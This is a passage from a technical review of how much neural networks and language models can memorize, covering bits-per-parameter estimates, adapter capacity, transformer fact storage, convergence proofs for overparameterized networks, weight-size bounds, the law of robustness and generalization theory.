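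The same subtraction would be misleading for ordinary text. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a model with 8.1 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, also with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. The model needed about 4.1 bits per token on articles it had not seen, instead of 11, because it had learned some English. For real text, Morris and colleagues therefore use the code length under a stronger reference model as the baseline, and count only the bits the trained model saves beyond that.

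### The plateau at 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues trained models of fixed size on growing sets of random sequences. The total number of memorised bits rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this estimate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 sequences of 704 bits. If it trains on 10,000 such sequences, the total stays near 3.6 million bits, an average of about 360 bits per sequence.

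The capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and 3.83 for models trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore added only 9%. The memorised bits fill about 22% of a 16-bit parameter and 12% of a 32-bit one, so training leaves most of the available storage unused. The estimate is still about 3.6 in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 under the new title *How much can language models memorize?*

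Models trained on real text also memorised more as the training set grew, until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point they memorised less of each text and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for individual texts can reduce its error further only by using patterns that many texts share.

Capacity per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels.

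### Factual knowledge and repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Together with the choice of pronoun, these facts carry 47.6 bits per person. The biographies are in ordinary English sentences, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts and names, because the wording is partly predictable.

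After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with one million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth and width. Models were almost perfectly accurate when the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. Data on ten million people contain about 516 million bits, including about four bits for each name. At 1.8 bits per parameter, a model with 290 million parameters should be large enough.

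With only 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so one pass through a large collection of text can include a thousand exposures to a well-known fact. Rare facts therefore take up more parameters per bit than common ones.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models also needed fewer presentations to memorise a random binary sequence, and that large enough models needed only one. Training on random sequences made a model faster at memorising new ones, although the sequences had nothing in common that could help predict them.

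Allen-Zhu and Li tested what else changes the capacity for facts:

- **Architecture:** With 1,000 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made no difference. With 100 exposures, it reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.
- **Precision:** Rounding the trained weights from 16 to 8 bits had almost no effect. Rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.
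- **Useless text:** When seven out of eight training tokens came from text without useful facts, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3.
- **Labels for good sources:** A special token at the start of every useful text, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

A model that can reproduce a text may still be unable to use the facts in it. When every biography had only one wording, models could learn it word for word and still fail at almost all questions about the person. They could answer such questions when each biography appeared in several wordings.

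The 2 bits per parameter for facts and the 3.6 bits per parameter for random tokens measure different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which the 2-bit figure doesn't include. The two experiments also differ in how often the models saw each item.

### Adapters with fewer trainable parameters

People often adapt an existing language model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. The most common method, LoRA, adds a matrix product BA to a weight matrix W, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank r = 1 has 2,000 parameters, compared with a million in W.

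Tan, Du and Feng trained such adapters on random sequences of 704 bits. They used a small transformer with 2.2 million parameters, which let them train much longer than would be practical with a large one.

| Trained parameters | Number | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
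| Rank 5, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored about 50% more than an adapter of almost the same size on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter can change the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions.

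All the figures were still rising when training ended, by 2% to 7% over the last doubling of training time. The whole model reached 3.95 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues measured at the same precision. Their figure of 3.6 is therefore better seen as a typical result of long training than as a hard limit.

An adapter can lose most of its capacity if the scale of the model's outputs is badly set. On a randomly initialised model, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter because the fixed output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. At that probability, encoding a correct token still takes 5.6 bits, so the adapter could store at most about half of each token's 11 bits. Adding a single trainable number that scales the outputs raised the total stored from about 140,000 bits to 635,000.

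### How small a transformer can store a list of facts

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer's capacity grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. The facts in the study have three parts, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The model is given the first two parts and must name the third, which the team chose at random from all the entities.

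For each list of facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could store it without error. They tried many training settings, used the whole list in every training step, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The necessary width grew like the logarithm of the number of facts, N, so the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew like (log N)², much more slowly than N.

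The embedding table contains one vector for each token, and each vector's length equals the model's width. Every entity has its own token in these experiments, so the table grows with the number of entities.

| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter, all included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
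| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The widths are averages over three runs. For the longest list, the model has 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. Each fact names one of 16,640 entities, which takes 14 bits, so the list contains about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters outside the table could hold only about 148,000 bits, so the table must store most of the list.

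With all parameters included, capacity was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for every list of at least 1,560 facts, and it seemed to level off for the longest lists. In this range, the number of facts grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters because each fact in a longer list carries more bits. The experiments therefore support a roughly constant number of bits per parameter, even though the width grows very slowly.

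Basareh and colleagues also reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, adding relations to keep the number of facts at 9,216. This made the vocabulary 48 times smaller, but the necessary width rose from 6 to 45 because the model needed more parameters outside the table. If we count all parameters again, these models stored about 1.8 to 2.2 bits per parameter.

Adding layers at a fixed width of 8 raised the largest list from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with 16. The list grew less than proportionally to the number of layers, but so did the parameter count, because new layers do not enlarge the embedding table. Capacity was again about two bits per parameter at every depth tested. The team warns that deeper models used up more of the training budget, so longer training might increase their capacity.

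The width needed depended heavily on the search for good training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of log N. Random batches also caused sudden jumps in the error, which made small models look worse than they were.

Some architectures can store more than two bits per parameter. OLMo-3, a newer type of transformer, stored 6,240 facts with a width of only 6. This is about 2.7 bits per parameter, even if the model uses separate embedding tables for inputs and outputs.

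### What the theory allows for transformers

Kajitsuka and Sato's bound of about √N parameters is far below what training seems to need. Their construction first turns each sequence into a single number, as the one-layer transformer of Madden and colleagues does. The digit-extracting network then maps that number to its label.

To get this number, a feed-forward network assigns a value to each token, and self-attention averages the values over the sequence. For example, if the tokens A, B and C have the values 1, 10 and 100, AABC sums to 112 and ABBC to 121. Counting at most N well-chosen tokens is enough to tell N sequences apart, and a network with about √N parameters can produce suitable values. The average ignores order, so sequences that contain the same tokens and end in the same one must have the same label, unless the inputs also encode positions.

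As with ReLU networks, the parameters still hold about N bits in total. The construction also assumes that the tokens are given as vectors. If the model needs an embedding table, the number of parameters also depends on the vocabulary size, as in the experiments by Basareh and colleagues.

The saving also disappears for transformers when precision is fixed. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove that if a transformer's parameters have q decimal digits and its vocabulary has T symbols, some sets of N labeled sentences require on the order of N·log T / q parameters to memorize. When q, T and sentence length are fixed, on the order of N parameters is also enough for ordinary sets of sentences, up to logarithmic factors.

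This lower bound still holds when the transformer writes intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought). The steps add computation but not storage, because they depend on the same parameters and the same sentence.

Long sentences can also make a dataset hard to memorise, even when it has few samples. For any fixed size and precision, Yu and colleagues construct a set of at most ten sentences that no such transformer can memorise. The sentences use at most five different symbols, and each sentence's label depends on its length. Chain of thought does not help here either.

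### The exact capacity of a linear memory

Mathematicians have found the exact capacity of a much simpler model, the linear associative memory, which stores p pairs, such as cities and their countries, in one d × d matrix W. Each input has a random vector e, each output has a random vector u, and the score of an output for an input is u·We. The memory has stored a pair if the correct output scores highest among all p outputs.

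Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated that this is possible for all pairs, when d and p are large, as long as

p·ln p < d²/2.

They first derived the limit for a version in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. Barnfield and colleagues then proved it for the original problem, where all inputs share the same outputs. A matrix with d = 1,000 can store about 46,500 pairs. Choosing the right output from p possibilities takes log₂p bits, so the matrix's million weights hold about 720,000 bits, or 0.72 bits per weight.

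A simple way to build W is the Hebbian rule, which multiplies each output vector by its input vector and adds up the resulting matrices. The rule reaches only a quarter of the optimal capacity.

1. Scale W so that the scores of wrong outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p).
2. With the Hebbian rule, correct scores average about d/√p but also have a standard deviation of about 1. The lowest of them is about √(2 ln p) below the average.
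3. The lowest correct score must still exceed the highest wrong one, so d/√p has to be at least 2√(2 ln p). This gives p·ln p ≤ d²/8.

The optimal matrix raises almost all correct scores to the same level, just above the highest wrong score. Their average then only has to reach √(2 ln p), which gives d²/2. Giorlandino and colleagues saw this narrow range of correct scores in trained matrices. At the sizes they tested (d in the hundreds or less), matrices stored more than the formula predicts, because the capacity approaches its limit very slowly as p grows.

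The vectors in this model are random and fixed, so W alone has to store every pair. Basareh and colleagues' transformers could also adjust the vectors in the embedding table, where they stored most of the facts.

### Capacity compared with the training data

Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the 3.6-bit estimate comes from much smaller models.

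The 8-billion-parameter model has room for about one bit per 520 training tokens. If its training text contained just one bit of unpredictable information per token, the set would take up almost 1.9 terabytes, more than 500 times the model's capacity, and storing it would take over four trillion parameters. The model therefore cannot memorise its whole training set, though it may have enough parameters to memorise any particular book in it.

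*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* notes that large models can repeat training passages word for word when the prompt contains enough context, which allows outsiders to extract training data. But a correct continuation does not prove that the model stored the passage, since it may be able to predict a common phrase or a simple list. Morris and colleagues gave their models the beginnings of training texts and of new texts. Models trained on small datasets could complete all the training texts, while those trained on very large datasets without duplicates completed training texts hardly more often than new ones.

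Repetition strongly affects which passages a model stores. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, which carry 26.4 bits each, in the data for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The 36 hidden numbers contained about 950 bits, while an adapter of this size can probably hold millions. It had plenty of room for the numbers that appeared once, but three presentations were too few to store them fully.

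## What extra parameters do for training, weight size and smoothness

A network that is only just large enough to fit its training data can be very hard to train. Geiger and colleagues had to train networks close to this minimum size for a very long time, whereas Zhang's team used ordinary training settings to fit random labels with networks that had far more parameters than samples. Most proofs that larger networks are easier to train rely on a linear approximation.

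### Training as a system of linear equations

Suppose training starts from random weights θ₀, where the network's outputs on the N samples form the list F(θ₀). A small change Δ in the weights changes these outputs by approximately JΔ, where J is the Jacobian. If the approximation were exact, fitting the labels y would mean solving

JΔ = y − F(θ₀),

a system of N linear equations in p unknowns. If J has rank N, a solution exists for any labels. The squared error of a linear model has no bad local minima, so gradient descent would find one.

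The approximation is good only near θ₀, so Δ has to be short. Extra parameters make this possible. The equation Δ₁ = 1 has only one solution, with length 1. With 100 unknowns, the equation Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀₀ = 1 has a solution in which every unknown is 0.01, with length 0.1. Similarly, a wide network can change its outputs a lot while each weight changes very little.

### The tangent kernel and the speed of convergence

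Let u be the list of current outputs. With very small steps on the squared error, the weights move at the rate Jᵀ(y − u), so the outputs change at the rate

du/dt = K(y − u), where K = JJᵀ.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which has one row and one column per sample. Its entry for samples i and j measures how much a training step on sample j changes the output on sample i.

Suppose K for two samples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the steps reinforce each other and the errors shrink at the rate 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If one output is too low and the other is too high by the same amount, each step undoes most of the other and the errors shrink at the rate 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Two similar samples are therefore slow to fit if they have opposite labels.

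The rates 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of K. With N samples there are N eigenvalues, and the smallest, λ, determines the speed of the slowest part of training. If λ stays above some positive number c, the squared error E = ‖y − u‖² satisfies

dE/dt = −2(y − u)ᵀK(y − u) ≤ −2cE,

so E falls at least as fast as e^(−2ct), whatever the labels are. The smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when J has rank N, which requires at least N parameters.

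K changes during training because J depends on the weights. Du, Zhai and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) that K hardly changes in a very wide ReLU network. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and divides its output by √m. Its inputs have length 1. The main version of the proof covers training only the hidden units' input weights.

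1. At the start, K is close to its average over all random starting weights. The smallest eigenvalue of this average, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. K depends only on which units are active on which inputs. A unit can switch on or off for an input only if its weights move at least as far as its weighted sum was from zero at the start. If no unit moves farther than about λ₀/N², few units switch, and the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2.
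3. While it stays above λ₀/2, the error falls exponentially, so the weights soon stop moving. Each unit then travels a distance of at most about N/(λ₀√m), because its share of the output, and so its speed, is proportional to 1/√m.

Steps 2 and 3 each depend on the other's conclusion. But if m is large enough that N/(λ₀√m) is less than λ₀/N², neither can be the first to fail, so both hold throughout training. This requires m to be at least of order N⁶/λ₀⁴.

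For inputs of length 1, λ₀ is at most ½. The proof then requires more than 10¹⁹ hidden units for 1,000 samples, ignoring constants, although 1,000 units are enough to fit them.

Du and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs with 1,000 coordinates each. In wider networks, fewer units switched, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the error fell faster. The proven rate of convergence depends on λ₀ but not on the width, so it does not explain the difference in speed. Du and colleagues suggest that K is more stable in wider networks, so its smallest eigenvalue is larger during training.

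### From large powers of N to one layer of N units

The size of λ₀ depends on the data. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) uses the fact that λ₀ is at least of the order of φ/N² if the inputs have length 1 and are at least φ apart. If nothing else is known about the data, the width N⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes N¹⁴/φ⁴.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the approach to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. For separated data, gradient descent and SGD reach zero training error if the width is at least some polynomial in the number of samples N, the number of layers L and the inverse of the minimum distance between samples. The paper describes these polynomials as "quite large" and attributes most of their size to a worst-case treatment of the corners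 in the ReLU. According to a comparison in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the width in the 2018 result grows like N²⁴L¹², and Zou and Gu reduced this to N⁸L¹².

Much less width is enough for the kernel at the start of training. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) proved good lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue for deep ReLU networks in which one layer has about N units and the others have almost any width. But if the wide layer is the first hidden layer, its connections to the inputs alone number about N·d, or d per sample.

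### Proofs that need only about N parameters

*Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* avoids the linear approximation. Its network has d + 1 squaring units with output weight 1 and another d + 1 with output weight −1, and training adjusts only the input weights.

The d + 1 weight vectors of the positive units lie in a d-dimensional space, so some combination of them with coefficients c₁, c₂, … is zero. Now add t·c_i·v to the weight vector of each unit i, where t is a small number and v is any direction. The changes proportional to t cancel, and the output on an input x rises by a multiple of t²(v·x)². The same change to the negative units lowers the output by such an amount. One of the two changes therefore reduces the training error unless the errors e_k on the samples satisfy

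Σ e_k (v·x_k)² = 0 for every direction v.

For up to d(d + 1)/2 inputs in general position, this is possible only if every e_k is zero. Wherever the network has not yet fit the data, moving the weights in some direction lowers the loss, and the small random disturbances in the training method allow it to find that direction.

The paper extends the result to larger training sets, with N up to a fixed power of d. It adds a layer of random units in front and uses about √N units in each of two hidden layers. Training adjusts only the weights between these layers, and the proof requires adding a small random disturbance to the inputs. Both results use polynomial activations.

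The other proofs use the tangent kernel. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* analyses the linear equations directly, for a network with one hidden layer and random inputs on a sphere. It proves that the smallest eigenvalue of K is bounded away from zero once the number of input connections exceeds N by a factor of some power of a logarithm.

Random inputs with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular. With 100 coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two different inputs is typically about 0.1. Each entry of K is a sum of powers of the cosine between two inputs. For different inputs, the fifth power is only about 0.00001, but on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, every power is 1. The high powers therefore add almost nothing to K off the diagonal and about the same positive number to each diagonal entry, which raises all the eigenvalues.

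In a simulation with 20 coordinates and ReLUs, the smallest eigenvalue became positive and the training error fell to zero almost exactly when the number of parameters passed the number of samples. The logarithmic factor may therefore come from the method of proof.

Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved that SGD can train a network with N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to fit all but a fraction ε of N random inputs on a sphere with random yes/no labels. This takes on the order of N/ε² steps. The result covers most common activations, including the ReLU.

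At the start of training, the hidden units come in identical pairs with output weights B and −B, so the network outputs zero on every input. B is large, so a tiny change in the hidden weights changes the output substantially. The network can then fit the labels while the linear approximation still holds, but few people initialize networks this way.

A later proof allows more ordinary starting weights. Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, starts with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and takes a single gradient step. The step adds a small multiple of every input to every unit's weights, with a sign that depends on the label. For the absolute-value activation, an input's own contribution moves the network's output on that input by about ln d in the right direction. The starting output and the contributions of all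 other inputs total only about √(ln d), so for large d the output has the right sign on every sample.

The proof requires an activation whose slope averages to zero when its input is normally distributed, which excludes the ReLU. With q hidden units and d input coordinates, the theorem covers up to d·q/log⁴d samples. The logarithm greatly lowers this limit at practical sizes. Ignoring constants, a network with 10,000 hidden units and 10,000 input coordinates has 100 million weights, but the theorem covers only about 13,900 samples.

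Bombari, Amani and Mondelli proved in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) that the connections between a deep network's last two hidden layers are enough to fit the training data if they outnumber the N samples by a factor somewhat larger than log⁸N. The whole network then needs only about √N units, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires a smooth activation, layers that are each at most a constant factor wider than the one before, and inputs from a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one.

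Their theorem about gradient descent also uses pairs of units that cancel at the start. It multiplies the variance of the output weights by d³N², so for a training set the size of CIFAR-10, these weights start out billions of times larger than usual. The required network size includes a factor of log⁸N, which is more than a billion for a million samples, so the theorem describes how the required size grows but does not give a usable size. In an experiment with random data, ordinary starting weights and ReLUs, the training error of a four-layer network fell to zero once the widths were of order √N.

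| Source | Network | Size that is enough | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | N⁶/λ₀⁴ hidden units | No two inputs parallel |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Width polynomial in N, depth and inverse distance | Separated inputs |
| *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets* | One hidden layer, squaring units | 2d + 2 hidden units for d(d + 1)/2 samples | General position |
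| Daniely | One hidden layer, most activations | About N parameters | Random inputs and labels, a few errors allowed |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | About N parameters between the last two hidden layers | Random inputs, very large output weights at the start |

The last two rows leave out logarithmic factors. No proof in the table covers an ordinary ReLU network with about N parameters, ordinary starting weights and arbitrary separated data. Such networks often train well in experiments, so the proofs probably still require more than training needs.

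### Spare capacity and training time

Extra parameters also shorten training. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured how long small two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 take to fit random labels on four-token sequences. They recorded the first epoch in which training accuracy reached 99% and averaged it over up to ten runs for each combination of model and dataset.

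They compare the number of bits in the labels with the capacity of the model, which they had measured at about 0.785 bits per parameter. Let f be the bits in the labels divided by this capacity. Models and datasets of different sizes fell roughly on one curve,

epochs ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1f),

for values of f between 0.018 and 0.513.

One of their datasets has 6,328 random labels with 115 possible values, or about 43,300 bits. The formula gives these training times:

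| f | Parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.25 | 221,000 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 1,100,000 | 21 |

Doubling the size of a half-full model lets it train in about one-sixteenth as many epochs. Each further doubling helps less, because the formula never gives fewer than 12 epochs.

Larger models also need more computation per epoch. If this computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the total over training is lowest at f = 1/11.1, or 0.09. At that point the model has about 11 times the capacity it needs, or 14 parameters per bit, and training takes about 33 epochs. A model near its minimum size would therefore need more total computation to store random labels than this larger model, even though it has fewer weights to update.

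Song and Ye present the exponential as an empirical fit to their data, so it may not hold outside the measured range or for other architectures. For a fixed model, it predicts that training on more data takes more epochs, but Attri and Guth found the opposite for image networks with random labels. Both results may hold if the image networks used only a small part of their capacity. The curve is almost flat there, so other effects, such as the number of steps per epoch, can matter more.

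### How large the weights have to be

A small network may be able to fit its data only with very large weights. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* measures this for networks with one hidden layer by the total weight

W = Σ |a_i| · √(‖w_i‖² + b_i²),

where unit i has input weights w_i, bias b_i and output weight a_i. Rescaling a ReLU's weights in a way that keeps the function the same also leaves W unchanged. Earlier work had linked the total weight more closely than the number of units to how well a network predicts new data.

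For random labels of 1 and −1 and inputs of length 1, W must be at least about √N/8, even if the network has a million units and fits the labels only roughly. The proof relies on measuring how strongly the outputs correlate with the labels.

1. Multiply each output by its label and add up the products. An exact fit gives N. If the squared error is at most half of what it would be for a network that always outputs zero, the sum is still at least N/4.
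2. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units. If we rescale every unit so that √(‖w‖² + b²) = 1, the weights in this sum add up to W in absolute value. At least one rescaled unit must therefore have a correlation of at least N/(4W) with the labels.
3. No unit can correlate that well with random labels if W is small. For a linear unit, the correlation is w·Σy_kx_k − b·Σy_k. The random signs mostly cancel, so both sums have a typical size of only √N. A ReLU has a slope of at most 1, and a standard result about random signs shows that it can do no better on average. The best possible correlation is therefore at most about 2√N.

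Combining the last two steps gives N/(4W) ≤ 2√N, or W ≥ √N/8. For 10,000 samples this is 12.5.

The ReLU version of Baum's construction needs far more total weight, because each of its pairs divides by a small number δ. For random inputs on a sphere, the slabs are so thin that δ can typically be at most about 1/(N√d), so each pair has a weight of at least about N√d. There are on the order of N/d pairs, which makes the total weight at least of order N²/√d. The construction that uses random hyperplanes and small adjustments, as in the tangent kernel approach, also divides by a small δ and has a total weight of at least order N√N.

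For N = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants, these totals are about ten million for Baum's construction and one million for the second, compared with 100 for √N. Both constructions use close to the smallest possible number of units, which might suggest that small networks need large weights.

The paper shows that it does not. Its third construction, the harmonic network, has a total weight of order √N and a number of units of order N/d, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the accuracy. The main idea is to avoid dividing by a small number.

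A pair of units estimates a derivative by comparing the activation at w + δv and w − δv. For the cubic activation with w = v = 1 and δ = 1, this gives (2³ − 0³)/2 = 4, but the derivative is 3. Making δ small reduces the error but increases the weights. Instead, we can let a be each of the four complex numbers 1, i, −1 and −i in place of δ, compute (1 + a)³/a, and average the results. The four results are 8, 2 + 2i, 0 and 2 − 2i. Their average is exactly 3 because the unwanted terms cancel, even though none of the values of a is small.

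Ordinary networks don't use complex weights, and the ReLU can't be suitably extended to complex numbers. The proof therefore starts with polynomial activations, then replaces each polynomial with randomly chosen ReLUs that match it on average. The proof requires nearly perpendicular inputs of length 1. The fit is approximate, and the method may fail to fit a small number of samples, about d if the inputs are random.

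Adding units cannot raise the smallest possible total weight, because the extra units' output weights can be zero. But for random labels, extra units cannot lower it below √N/8. The harmonic network comes close to this limit with about N parameters, so parameters beyond that can reduce the total weight only by logarithmic factors and the factor for accuracy, at least for approximate fits of such data.

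### Smoothness and the law of robustness

Extra parameters matter much more if the fitted function has to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest slope of the function anywhere. If a function is very steep, a tiny change in a picture can change its label. Their law of robustness states that a function with p parameters that fits noisy labels on N samples must have a slope of at least about

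L ≥ √(Nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. With p close to N, the slope is of order √d. Keeping it below a fixed number requires on the order of N·d parameters, or d times as many as an ordinary fit.

The argument is easiest to follow when each label is 1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, and the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1.

On such a sphere, a function with a small slope is nearly constant. Its value at a random point typically differs from its average by about L/√d. With 1,000 coordinates and L = 5, the chance that it exceeds its average by 1 or more is at most about two in a billion. But to fit the labels, the function must equal 1 on about half of the samples and −1 on the other half, so on at least one of these halves its value must differ from its average by at least 1.

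For a single function chosen in advance, the probability of this happening on N/2 random samples is at most about e^(−cNd/L²), where c is a constant. A network with p parameters and bounded weights can represent only about e^(p·log) clearly different functions, where "log" stands for a logarithmic factor. For one of them to succeed, p must therefore be at least of order Nd/L², up to logarithmic factors. Solving for L gives the law.

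N·d parameters are also enough for some families of functions to fit the data smoothly. Random inputs on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, so we can place a separate bump around each one, with a height of 1 or −1 and a slope of about 1.4. Storing the centre of each bump takes d numbers, so N bumps take about N·d parameters.

The proof has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, and the function must fit them more closely than the noise-free rule would. The inputs must come from a distribution on which smooth functions are nearly constant, or from a mixture of such distributions. The weights must be bounded, and a small change in them must not change the output too much. Otherwise a few parameters could produce an unlimited number of functions, as the single weight of the sine unit does.

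These assumptions limit what the law implies for real networks. If the labels follow a smooth rule without noise, a small network may be able to fit them smoothly. Zhang's team used images with 2,352 numbers each, so N·d is about 118 million, while their small Inception had 1.65 million parameters. Leaving out constants, the formula then gives a slope of about eight for random labels. But images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The networks of Geiger and colleagues could classify handwritten digits well from only ten numbers per image. The relevant d may therefore be much smaller than the number of pixels, and it is hard to determine for a given collection of images.

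The law is also only a lower limit, so it does not guarantee that training a network with N·d parameters produces a smooth function. Because L is the largest slope anywhere, a function can have a large L and still be flat around every image that people are likely to show it.

### Fits that tolerate perturbed inputs

A more direct requirement is that the network give the correct label everywhere in a ball around each training input. The ball's radius is again a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. Kim and colleagues prove that larger balls require a wider first layer.

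An example shows why. The inputs are the origin, labeled no, and the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all others, labeled yes. Each yes input is at distance 1 from the origin, so the balls have radius ρ/2. The output of a first layer with m units depends only on the input's projection onto the m-dimensional space spanned by the layer's weight vectors. The squared lengths of the projections of the d yes inputs add up to at most m, so at least one projection has length at most √(m/d). If this is less than ρ, the ball around that input and the ball around the origin overlap when projected onto the space. The network then gives the same output to a point that should be yes and a point that should be no. So m must be at least ρ²d.

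For general N, some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ² times the smaller of N − 1 and d units. With N = 50,000 images of d = 3,072 numbers each, the minimum is 31 units for ρ = 0.1 and 768 units for ρ = 0.5. The 768 units have about 2.4 million connections to the inputs.

The VC dimension gives a second lower bound, on the order of √(N/(1 − ρ²)) parameters when ρ² is at most 1 − 1/d. This bound is close to √N for small ρ and rises to √(Nd) as the balls grow until they almost touch.

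For the same images and ρ = 0.5, their construction needs on the order of N·d²·ρ⁴ parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 30 billion, more than 10,000 times the lower bound of 2.4 million. There is no such gap for very small balls, where about √N parameters are enough.

This does not contradict the law of robustness, because a function can be flat inside every ball and very steep between them. A smooth fit does have to be correct near each sample, since a function that equals 1 or −1 on each sample and has a slope of at most L keeps the right sign within a distance of 1/L from every sample. The constructions with √N parameters also use extremely precise weights and assume no noise in the labels, so Bubeck and Sellke's proof that smooth fits need about N·d parameters does not cover them.

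## Fitting everything and still predicting well

The small Inception network fit its CIFAR-10 training set perfectly with either true or random labels. It classified about 86% of new images correctly after training on true labels but only about 10% after training on random ones. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so any explanation of this difference in accuracy has to involve them, but most standard measures of a model's complexity don't depend on the labels.

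### Bounds that cover every function in the class

Learning theory usually limits the gap between training error and test error (the error on new data) by measuring how flexible the model is. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class H of functions can match random labels. For N inputs, toss a coin to give each a label σ_k of 1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the result over all possible tosses:

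R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/N) Σ σ_k h(x_k) ].

If the functions output only 1 and −1, a class that contains only "always 1" and "always −1" has a complexity of about 0.008 on 10,000 inputs, because coin tosses usually split almost evenly. A class that can fit every labeling has a complexity of 1.

By a standard theorem for yes/no labels, with high probability every function in the class has a test error of at most its training error plus R(H) plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. If R(H) is 1, the theorem guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* concludes that such bounds cannot explain why large networks predict well. Bounds based on the VC dimension also fail, because a network that can fit every labeling of its N training inputs has a VC dimension of at least N.

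The paper also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training sample can change the result in the worst case. Uniform stability depends on the training algorithm but not on the labels. A guarantee that ignores the labels must also hold for random ones, where training error is zero and test error is 90%, so it must allow a gap of 90 percentage points.

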